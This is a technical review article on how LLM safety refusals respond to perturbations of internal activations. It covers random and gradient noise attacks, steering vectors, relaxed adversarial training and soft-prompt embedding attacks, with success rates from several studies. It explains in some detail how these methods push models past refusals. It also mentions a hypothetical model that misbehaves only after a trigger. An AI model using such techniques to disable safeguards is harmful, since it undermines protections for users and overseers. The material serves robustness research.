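# Robustness of large language models to perturbations of their internal representations

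## What a latent perturbation is and how robustness to one is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies that build chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, and the usual way to check that training is to send the model many prompts and read the replies. Another way is to change the model's internal representations while leaving the prompt alone. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. Anyone with access to the running model can change these numbers partway through and see how this affects the reply. A change to these numbers is called a latent perturbation. A model is robust to it to the extent that its behaviour, especially its refusals, stays the same.

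### From a request to a reply

Before a language model processes a request such as "Write a phishing email", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) write the sum for token i as eᵢ + pᵢ.

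From there on each token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + (output of layer j)

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions (in chat models, only from earlier tokens to later ones), and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. The vector at any point in this computation is called an activation. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

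After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given the phishing request, a safety-trained model should put most of the probability on a word that begins a refusal. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

A perturbation can be added to the residual stream at the embeddings or after any layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. Attention can also carry the perturbation to later tokens, so a change at one position may affect every word of the reply.

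Failures are easier to search for in activations than in text. Activations vary continuously, so a computer can use gradients to calculate directly which small shift would change the output most. Gradients can guide a search over prompts only indirectly, because tokens are discrete and there is no word a little way from "email" in the direction of "letter".

### The perturbed activation

Write h for the activation at some layer and token position, and δ for the vector that the experimenter adds. The later layers then run as usual on

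h′ = h + δ

Nearly every method in this field fits that formula, including some that look different at first. Directional ablation, for instance, removes an activation's component along a unit vector r, which amounts to setting δ = −(h·r)r. A claim that a model is robust to latent perturbations means very little without specifying where δ was added, how large it could be and how the experimenters chose it.

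What a latent perturbation tests depends on the layer where it is added. An addition just before the unembedding can raise the probability of any word directly, so a failure there shows only that the unembedding works. Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, made this point in 2022 with the example of a model trained never to write "kill", which anyone who controls the final layer can still force to produce the word. An addition to the embeddings is the closest to a change of wording. Most of the interest is in the layers between, where the model still has processing to do on the altered vector. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried many layers for their defence and kept one that gave good results. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means the reported figures are for a favourable layer.

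Token positions matter for a similar reason. Steering, as Mishra and colleagues define it, adds the same vector at every position in both the request and the generated reply, so each new activation is computed from earlier ones that have already been changed. Adding the same δ only to the request is a much smaller intervention.

The size limit takes the form ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a norm, a measure of length. The same perturbation can have different sizes under different norms. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates and each one shifts by 0.01. The largest single shift (the L∞ norm) is 0.01, while the ordinary Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is 0.64. An L2 limit of 0.64 would also allow a single coordinate to shift by 0.64, which an L∞ limit of 0.01 forbids. The effect of a limit also depends on the activation's scale, since a shift of length 1 is large relative to an activation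 of length 5 but trivial relative to one of length 500. Casper and colleagues suspected that individual coordinates might differ in scale too and tried a normalised distance, but saw no clear difference in results. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range that unperturbed activations covered in the same batch, to reduce the risk of moving it into an irrelevant region.

The perturbation δ can be optimised separately for each prompt or shared across prompts. A δ optimised for a single prompt is far stronger, but it can be uninformative, because its thousands of adjustable numbers can be enough to encode the answer that the model was supposed to produce. For this reason, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used only universal attacks, which are optimised to work on any prompt. If one vector elicits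 many different answers, the content of those answers almost certainly came from the model.

The direction of δ can come from chance, from a gradient or from a concept. Chance is mostly useful as a control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along any direction fixed in advance, so random noise largely misses whatever directions govern refusal. A gradient-based search works out which small shift would raise the chance of a bad output fastest, takes a step that way, pulls δ back inside the size limit if it has strayed out, and repeats. (This is projected gradient descent, the method that Casper and colleagues used for all their attacks. For comparison they also trained models on random perturbations of the same length.) The concept-based route starts from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, D₊ and D₋, and subtracts the average activations:

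v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

When v is added to activations at a chosen strength, it is called a steering vector. The best-known contrast, between harmful and harmless requests, yields a refusal direction.

Adding random noise measures how sensitive the model is on average, while adding a concept vector tests one hypothesis about what drives its behaviour. A gradient search looks for the most harmful δ within the limit, but it can stall before finding it, so a failed search does not prove that no harmful δ exists.

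### Scoring the replies

To measure robustness, experimenters run a fixed list of harmful requests through the perturbed model, and a judge decides whether each reply complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds compliance. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so the judge is usually another language model with instructions on what to count as compliance. Che and colleagues used the automatic grader from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Any judge makes mistakes and has to decide whether borderline replies, such as vague and useless answers, count as compliance. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the judge and the requests were the same.

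A large enough perturbation can also make the model produce gibberish, which ordinary prompts rarely do. Suppose a perturbed model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 30 and replies incoherently to the other 30. The attack success rate is 40%, but a crude judge that counts every reply without a phrase like "I can't help with that" as compliance would report 70%. Crediting the model with resisting 60 attacks would be just as wrong, because a slightly gentler perturbation might have turned some of the incoherent replies into answers. Evaluations therefore need to count incoherent replies separately.

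Incoherence can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, which try to remove specific knowledge from a model, on hazardous biology. One method, Gradient Difference, cut the model's accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice exam from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. But it also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the model had lost most of its ability to write as well as the biology. Gradient Difference scored 0.17 on their summary measure, which subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of the targeted knowledge and is scaled so that 1 is ideal.

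### Who would edit an activation?

An attacker who has a model's weights, whether downloaded from an open model or stolen from a closed one, can run the model and add anything to its activations. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open models, did not include tampering attacks. Latent robustness is only part of the defense needed, because the same attacker can also retrain the weights. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, retraining was especially effective at bringing suppressed knowledge back.

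Users of a closed model can only send it text, but testers may still want to perturb its activations as a diagnosis. Casper and colleagues want models to withstand jailbreaks, trojans and other failures that nobody found before release, and they state that attackers with access to activations are not the threat they have in mind. Testing with prompts is a weak way to find such failures, because the worst reply testers find is only a lower bound on how bad the replies can get. Testers cannot try every prompt, since there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues compare perturbing activations to structural engineering, where designers make a building able to carry several times the load they expect.

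So the same measurement can support different conclusions. A perturbation that makes an open model comply with 90% of harmful requests is a working attack. The same result in a closed model only suggests a possible attack, and its importance depends on whether some prompt could do comparable damage.

### The relaxation argument

Why would anyone expect a failure in activation space to reveal something about prompts? Let f(x) be the internal state that prompt x produces at some layer, with the vectors at all token positions taken together, and let L measure how badly the model behaves from that state onward. Testers would like to know the largest value of L over all prompts, which is hopeless to compute. So they start from one prompt x₀ and search every state within a distance ε of f(x₀), whether or not any prompt leads there:

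max of L(f(x₀) + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε  ≥  max of L(f(x)) over all prompts x with ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ε

The inequality holds because the search on the left includes every prompt state on the right. Removing a constraint, here the requirement that some prompt produce the state, is called a relaxation. It makes the problem easier to solve, and the worst case either stays the same or gets worse. If the model behaves acceptably at the worst point in the region, it behaves acceptably on every prompt whose state falls inside, including prompts nobody has thought of. This guarantee requires the search to have found the true worst point, and it does not cover a jailbreak whose state lies outside the region.

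The idea predates the experiments on chat models. By 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed relaxing the search for bad inputs, for example by letting the adversary control part of a model's internal computation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) developed the proposal and repeated Christiano's example of why it might be necessary. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored, and behave badly from then on. No tester could write the prompt that exposes this behavior without factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors while the model is in use.

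The way out that Hubinger describes is to ask the adversary for a "pseudo-input", a description of a situation such as "an input that contains the factors", in place of the input itself. Christiano had set two conditions. A good model must still be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if it exists. Hubinger then estimated the danger of a description as a product:

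P(the description fits a situation in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits)

In 2022, Jermyn proposed latent adversarial training, which moves the search into the activations and trains the model against what the search finds. He argued that the model presumably contains an internal switch that flips when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, so the adversary only has to flip that switch and does not need the factors.

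The first term in Hubinger's product discounts situations that will never come up, but a search over activations has no such term. It only limits the size of the perturbation to ε, and distance in activation space is at best a rough substitute for likelihood.

### States that no prompt produces

Some of the states a latent search finds may correspond to no input, so a failure there may be one that no user could cause. Casper and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but observed that the freedom to search such states also gives the method a chance of catching unforeseen failures.

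Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely differs from every state a prompt could produce. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. That function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one setting of the weights at which the two states differ therefore proves that an exact match has probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. They argue that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. The result covers steering vectors made by subtracting averages. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's state at one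 token will almost surely fail to do so at the next.

The theorem gives a prompt zero probability of exactly reproducing a steered state, but it does not rule out a prompt that comes very close. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost surely have more than ten decimal places, yet there is always a ten-place number within a ten-billionth of it. Later layers respond continuously to their input, so a prompt whose state came close enough to a steered one would give nearly the same next-token probabilities. The theorem sets no lower bound on that distance, and experiments provide only limited evidence about it. On three open models, Mishra and colleagues tried to invert steered activations back into tokens and also tried prompts padded with worked examples, and the resulting states stayed well away from the steered ones. But a failed search over prompts is weak evidence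 that no closer prompt exists, and people turned to activation space because prompt searches gave such weak evidence.

They also make the stronger claim that the result shows no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. That does not follow if "behaviour" means the output the user sees, because different internal states can lead to the same reply. A jailbreak that gets a model to write a phishing email is harmful whether or not the model's activations match a steering vector. They are still right to warn that success at steering a model is not, by itself, evidence that a prompt could do the same.

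Experimenters can limit the problem by restricting δ. Jermyn suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. If the adversary still succeeds every time, that suggests the restrictions are too loose. If they are too tight, the search may no longer include the states that real jailbreaks produce. The relaxation argument does not determine the right setting, so the only way to find out whether a latent test is informative about prompts is to compare its results with those of prompt attacks.

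## How safety behaviour responds to random and gradient-based noise in the middle layers

Random noise is the simplest vector to add to an activation. Too little should change nothing, and too much should make the reply incoherent. Experimenters have often found a range in between where a safety-trained model still writes readable text but complies with more harmful requests. How serious this looks depends a lot on how they scaled the noise and what they counted as a success.

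### Why small perturbations often do nothing

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, fed ten-token snippets of web text to GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. They rotated the last token's activation in an early layer by increasing angles in random directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch that Heimersheim and Mendel call an activation plateau. The plateau disappeared when they started from a random vector instead of an activation from the model.

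Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern between pairs of prompts. They took the final-token activations of two prompts after the first layer, A and B, and ran the rest of the model on the mixture

A + α(B − A)

while raising α from 0 to 1. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". For pairs like this, which call for different next words, the output stayed close to what A produces, jumped, and then stayed close to what B produces. For near-synonyms such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions. Inside a region the output hardly changes, and at the border it changes abruptly.

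Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper over the course of training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. Most of this evidence comes from the first layer. The one comparison for a later layer, in a small Qwen model, showed a gentler but still clear jump. Gemma, Google's family of open models, was an exception to the pattern.

Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateaus as error correction. A model seems to represent far more features than it has coordinates, so the directions for different features overlap, and each active feature leaks slightly into the readings of others. The model can stop this leakage from building up if its neurons don't respond to small signals. For example, if a neuron responds only when the reading for its feature exceeds 0.3, a leak of 0.1 has no effect. A random perturbation changes a great many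 readings by a small amount each, so it can grow quite long before any one reading passes the threshold.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. A commenter on the original post argued that plateaus would appear even without overlapping features, and Heimersheim accepted that some other form of error correction could produce them. He and Mendel had also found that a perturbation towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than a random one, as the theory predicts. Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because of work with a better random baseline, described in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports no plateaus around artificial activations built from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations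 into many candidate features. A model's tolerance for noise may therefore be limited to states it normally produces, in which case an activation already pushed away from those states would tolerate further noise less well.

These experiments measured next-token predictions on ordinary text and did not test refusals. If refusing and complying lie in different stable regions, a safety-trained model should be unaffected by small noise and then fail quite suddenly as the noise grows. The way software picks tokens could add another threshold. If it always picks the most probable token, the reply stays the same when the probability of a refusal falls from 99% to 60%.

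### Testing refusals with scaled noise

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly with what they call an activation steering attack. A revised version appeared at a 2026 computational linguistics conference as *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list. For each request, they drew a random vector δ, rescaled it, and added it at one layer, first at the end of the prompt and then before each new token of the reply. They repeated this for every layer of every model, for a total of 43,200 runs.

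The rescaling works as follows, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a vector's coordinates:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

The rescaled noise δ′ has the same mean and spread as the activation h. Without rescaling, Llama models tended to produce nonsense, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 was too large relative to their activations.

Gu and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity by the likelihood of its original reply. They record the reply y that the unperturbed model gives to request x, then perturb the model and compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the same reply:

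NLL = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model originally gave its refusal a probability of 0.9, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that refusal was about 0.1. If noise cuts the probability to 0.01, the NLL rises to 4.6. Measuring this doesn't require a judge or an example of a harmful reply. Random noise consistently raised the NLL, which Gu and colleagues take as confirmation that noise destabilises refusal in particular. But the NLL would also rise if the model switched to a differently worded refusal, and it rose in base models too, which have had no safety training. A rise in NLL shows that the reply is sensitive to the noise, but only a judge can tell whether the new reply is harmful.

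Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged the replies and was instructed to count irrelevant or nonsensical ones as safe. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 sampled replies, more often than the two other models tested. However, some attacks counted as successful achieved little. The paper's example of a successful attack is a single sentence that announces a guide to the forbidden task but gives no instructions.

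The table gives attack success rates for two safety-trained models. "Worst layer" is the rate at the layer where noise succeeded on the most requests, and "any layer" is the share of requests on which noise succeeded at one or more layers.

| Model | No noise | Random, worst layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, worst layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
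| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18% | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

All the attack figures here are the same in the preprint and the conference paper. The conference paper also has a bar chart of the random attack with slightly different values: 43% and 80% for the Qwen model, and 42% and 92% for the Llama model. Llama-2-13B-Chat was the most resistant of the eight models in that chart, at 23% for its worst layer and 52% for any layer.

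### Counting success at any layer

The 96% attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works, one at each layer. Noise at the most vulnerable layer succeeded on only 41 of 100 requests. The attack succeeded on another 55 only with noise at a different layer.

Attacking a request at many layers can turn a modest success rate into a very high one. If a request had an independent 10% chance of failing at each of 32 layers, it would fail at least once 97% of the time. Likewise, a judge that wrongly marked 5% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, would count 81% of perfectly robust requests as broken across 32 layers. Real failures are not independent, since Gu and colleagues found that a request that fails at one layer tends to fail at many others. This clustering reduces the inflation in the overall rate but does not remove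 it.

A figure for the typical layer would be more informative, and can be calculated from Gu and colleagues' data. Across eight models, the judge confirmed that noise had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one in 4,862 of 29,600 combinations of request and layer, or about 16%.

The two ways of counting differ most in an extra test that Gu and colleagues ran on harmful requests in Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 32% of the requests without noise, 36% with noise at its worst layer, and 97% when a request counted if noise at any layer led the model to comply. The percentages imply slightly different numbers of scored requests, so the rise from 32% to 36% may not be real. A fairer baseline for the 97% would also have given the unperturbed model 32 attempts at each request.

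The choice of measure also affects their main conclusion. They argue that safety training is shallow because safety-trained models behave much more like their base models under attack. For Llama-3.1-8B, the any-layer figures are close, at 98% for the base model and 92% for the safety-trained one, but both are near the maximum. At the worst layer, the figures are 66% and 42%, a gap of 24 points, down from 31 before the attack. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the worst-layer gap is wider than it was without noise. Only Llama-3.2-3B clearly converges with its base model, with the gap shrinking from 34 points to 12.

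An attacker who has the weights can try every layer and keep the most useful reply, so the any-layer figure is relevant to that threat, provided the replies are actually harmful. The worst-layer figure is much easier to interpret when comparing how robust two models are.

### Are these perturbations minor?

The preprint's abstract describes the perturbations as "minor latent shifts", and the conference version still calls them minor. Their own formula shows otherwise. For any vector, the average of the squared coordinates equals the squared mean plus the variance. Since δ′ has the mean and standard deviation of h, with n coordinates,

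‖δ′‖² = n(μ(h)² + σ(h)²) = ‖h‖²

so the perturbation is exactly as long as the activation itself. This holds whatever δ was before rescaling, so it applies to the gradient variant too.

Because δ′ and h have the same length, their sum points halfway between them. If the mean of h is close to zero, a random δ′ is almost perpendicular to h, because a random vector has little of its length along any fixed direction. The noise then turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 41% longer. If the mean is not close to zero, δ′ shares that part of h, so the turn is smaller.

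Half of the perturbed vector's squared length is now noise, which corresponds to a 45-degree turn from the original. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output barely changed until the activation vector had turned by about 40 degrees, so one would expect a plateau to end at about this size. The comparison is loose because they tested a different model and perturbed an early layer.

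Rescaling the noise to match an activation's mean and spread does not ensure that the probe stays within the model's "natural latent space", although Gu and colleagues write that it does. Shuffling an activation's coordinates would also preserve their mean and spread, but it would destroy nearly everything the activation represents. The match also applies only to the noise, since the sum h + δ′ has a wider spread than h.

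The evidence that the text stays readable is stronger. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 4.0 on normal replies to 7.8 on replies under rescaled noise, a fairly small change. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 886 to 702, while noise without rescaling sent it above 600,000. The Llama baseline of 886 is strange, because a model's own normal replies should have low perplexity. A few extreme replies may dominate the average.

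Dilution may explain how noise this large can weaken refusals while leaving the text readable. Random noise barely changes the activation's component along the refusal direction, but each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. When noise has made the activation 41% longer, rescaling reduces every original component to about 71% of its former strength. If a refusal depends on some signal exceeding a threshold, this 29% reduction could be enough to prevent it on borderline requests. Nobody has tested this explanation on these attacks.

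The results are still useful as a stress test because they show that refusals can fail when half of a layer's input is noise, even though the model can still form sentences. All the attacks used full-length noise, so the results do not show what noise a tenth as long would do.

### Using a gradient to choose the direction

For the gradient variant, Gu and colleagues append the opening of a harmful answer to the request and compute the gradient of the model's loss on that opening with respect to the activation. They keep only the sign of each coordinate and rescale the result to the usual length. This takes a single step and is much simpler than the repeated search Casper and colleagues used. The gradient attack raised success at the worst layer from 45% to 74% for the Qwen model and from 41% to 82% for the Llama model. Since the length is the same in both attacks, the difference comes from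 the direction.

The size of that difference is uncertain because the random attack's success depends on which vector is drawn. With three random seeds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the random attack succeeded 42%, 56% and 65% of the time at the most vulnerable layer. Measured against the 65% result, the gradient attack's advantage would be 17 percentage points instead of 41. On the base version of the same model, the gradient attack did slightly worse than random noise.

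The direction of the step is also puzzling. In both versions of the paper, the formula adds the gradient of the loss on the harmful text, which should make that text less likely if the step is small. Either the formula is missing a minus sign or the step is too long for the gradient to predict its effect.

They also infer that activation space is steeper around harmful replies than around refusals, because using a refusal in place of the harmful opening lowered the attack's success rate at the Qwen model's worst layer from 74% to 28%. If the minus sign is missing, though, the second attack was pushing the model towards a refusal, so its lower success rate is unsurprising.

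As each kind of perturbation grows from zero, NLL rises about 2.4 times as steeply along the gradient as along a random direction, according to the preprint. This comparison used 20 samples on Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which is a base model, so it provides little evidence about safety training.

Gu and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layer differed between models and between the base and safety-trained versions of the same model. It changed again when they trained models to withstand the noise. A test that perturbs only one layer could therefore miss most of a model's vulnerabilities.

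### Longer replies and a combined attack

Because noise is added before every token, its effects can build up. An early change in wording becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Gu and colleagues found that success rates rose as they let replies run from 20 tokens to 100. The difference between the perturbed and unperturbed next-token probabilities also grew steadily with position in the reply.

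Neither trend isolates the effect of accumulating noise. A longer reply contains more text that the judge could flag as harmful. Once two replies have started with different words, their next-token probabilities will diverge even if the noise stops. Adding noise only to the first few tokens would separate these effects.

They also combined noise with GCG, a prompt attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a short GCG search succeeded on 14% of requests without noise and 93% with it. They conclude that noise makes the model easier to jailbreak with a prompt, but random noise alone had already succeeded on 92% to 96% of requests to this model at one or more layers. On Llama-3.2-3B-Base, the combination succeeded on only 69% of requests, compared with 96% for noise alone. The combined test used replies of just 20 tokens, which may explain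 the lower figure. Even so, these results don't show that the two attacks help each other.

### Noise of a fixed size at every layer

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ at all layers at once, rather than scaling the noise to each activation. They borrowed the idea from research that uses noise to detect models that underperform on purpose. For each model, they looked for a range of σ that changed the results but left the text coherent. They ran 12 trials at each noise level on harmful requests that models usually refuse, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

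The table gives the highest average rate of harmful replies for each model and the σ at which it occurred.

| Model | No noise | With noise | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B IT | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
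| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

The roughly 300-fold difference in σ between Gemma-2 27B and Qwen2 7B does not measure their relative robustness, because Gemma-2 27B's activation vectors may be longer. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, a σ of 0.0095 gives noise with a length of about 0.61 at each layer. Without the length of the activations, we cannot convert this into an angle to compare with the 45 degrees in Gu and colleagues' attack. Fresh noise at 32 layers also adds up to nearly six times the noise at one layer, even without counting how later layers change it.

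The success rates are easier to compare. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shahani and Scheutz got harmful replies to 31% of requests, while Gu and colleagues' random noise succeeded on roughly 40% to 65% at the worst layer. The two studies used different requests and judges, so close agreement would be partly luck. Both rates are far below the any-layer figure of 96%.

Shahani and Scheutz's results also fit the idea of a plateau with an edge. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful rate rose from 2% at a σ of 0.0070 to 9% at 0.0080 and 31% at 0.0095.

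The two studies disagree about Qwen2.5. Shahani and Scheutz found no noise level at which it gave harmful replies. As noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which Qwen's developers used to reward harmless replies, had built safety more deeply into the model. But Gu and colleagues' noise made Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct give harmful replies to 45% of requests when applied at the most vulnerable layer, according to a judge told to count nonsense as safe. Perhaps noise at every layer destroys this model's ability to write before it weakens refusals, while noise at a single layer does not. In that case, the absence of harmful replies in the first study would have little to do with how the model learned to refuse.

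The paper's abstract states that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection, but the experiment behind this claim tested arithmetic. Versions of Gemma 2B trained on school maths problems for different lengths of time scored about the same under heavy noise. The experiment does not show whether longer training on refusals would have the same result.

Another experiment allows a comparison between the effects of noise on safety and on maths. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, attempted 15 competition maths problems. It solved 4 without noise and an average of 0.8 at a σ of 0.008, though according to the paper the overall structure of its reasoning survived. At the same σ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to only 9% of requests, so on these figures maths performance fell sharply at a noise level that did little damage to refusals.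 The comparison is rough, because the two models had different training and a maths solution can run to thousands of tokens, any of which can go wrong. Testing whether refusals are unusually fragile would require comparing them with another trained behaviour in the same model, using replies of similar length.

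## Optimised changes to the input embeddings

Gu and colleagues' gradient attack took one step of fixed length in a middle layer. Experimenters who attack the input embeddings usually take many steps and often put no limit on how far the vectors move. With that much freedom they can get almost any text out of a model, so it matters how much of that text they supplied themselves.

### Why gradients work on embeddings but not on tokens

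A model looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Everything the model computes after the lookup is differentiable, so a gradient search can optimise the embeddings, but it can't optimise the choice of tokens directly because the lookup is discrete. The gradient at the embedding of "email" predicts the effect of small changes to that embedding, and the nearest other word may be well outside the range where the prediction holds. GCG, the prompt attack from the previous section, can therefore use gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, and must then run the model on the candidates to see which ones help.

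An embedding attack bypasses the table. The experimenter appends free vectors e to the request x (or alters the embeddings already there) and adjusts them to reduce

L(e) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, e, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

while the model's weights stay fixed. This is the NLL again, but now y is a text that the experimenter wants, where Gu and colleagues used the model's own reply. The choice of y largely determines what a success means. It can be the first few words of a compliant reply, or it can be the entire answer.

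### How much text one vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how far this control extends. He gave eight small models a prompt of random tokens and chose a random sequence as the target. He then optimised the embeddings of the first a tokens until the model's most probable continuation matched the target exactly. The longest target that he could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to a:

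t_max = κa

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can control by changing one embedding. If only a fraction f of the coordinates can change, or if one perturbation has to work on n pairs of prompts and targets at once, the relation becomes t_max = κfa/n. For Pythia-1.4B, κ is about 128, so an attacker who can change only half of one embedding's coordinates can control about 64 tokens.

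Fort explains the proportionality by counting bits. An embedding has d coordinates of p = 16 bits each, and picking one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits, or about 15.6 for these models. He defines attack resistance as the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit:

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

| Model | Coordinates (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
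|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |

The paper's abstract describes χ as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That fits the Pythia models, but χ is higher in the other three models, and in Phi-1 it is nearly twice the top of that range. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have embeddings of the same size, yet one vector controls three times as much text in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1.

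Fort also tried replacing tokens in Pythia-70M. He needed about 8 input tokens to force a single output token, compared with 1/24 of an embedding, a 200-fold difference. Most of the difference disappears when the inputs are measured in bits, with a resistance of 8.3 for the token attack and 21.7 for the embedding attack. Fort takes this as support for his view that a model is vulnerable because attackers control many more input dimensions than they need. However, the embedding figure counts all 16 bits of every coordinate, and he doubts that models use them all. If they use only 8, it falls to about 11. On either count, limiting users to tokens removes most of their control.

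These are old, small models, and later ones are easier to control with optimised inputs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of prose from one optimised vector, or 792 tokens of random words. They required 99% of tokens to be correct, with the correct preceding text supplied each time, which is a little looser than Fort's criterion. On random words, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens, close to Fort's 128. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 316 with the same embedding size of 2,048 coordinates, so embedding size can't be the whole explanation. Kuratov and colleagues think better pretraining accounts for some of the rest.

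They also found that a text comes back intact if its total surprise to the model, measured in bits, is below a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B the threshold is between about 4,500 and 4,900 bits, whether the text is an old novel, recent fan fiction or random words. Prose is more predictable than random words, so it has fewer bits of surprise per token and longer passages come back intact.

### Answer-forcing

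Fort's targets were random, so no model could have learned them or had a tendency to write them. The optimised vector contained the content and the model decoded it. This is an example of answer-forcing, in which a perturbation forces a particular output, so that the output is not evidence of the model's knowledge or dispositions. A 100-token recipe would fit into one Llama-3.1-8B embedding several times over, so an experimenter who optimises for the full recipe will probably get it, even if the model never learned it.

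Reciting a text this way may not involve understanding it either. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, adds tokens one by one until reconstruction fails. It links these embeddings to a loss of capability on other tasks.

### Getting past refusals

The best-known embedding attack on safety training forces only the opening of the model's answer. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested it on four open models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard (which is a safety classifier, not a chat assistant). The attack appends one or more vectors to each harmful request and optimises them, with no limit on their size, to produce an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is a guide". The model then generates the rest of the answer without further forcing.

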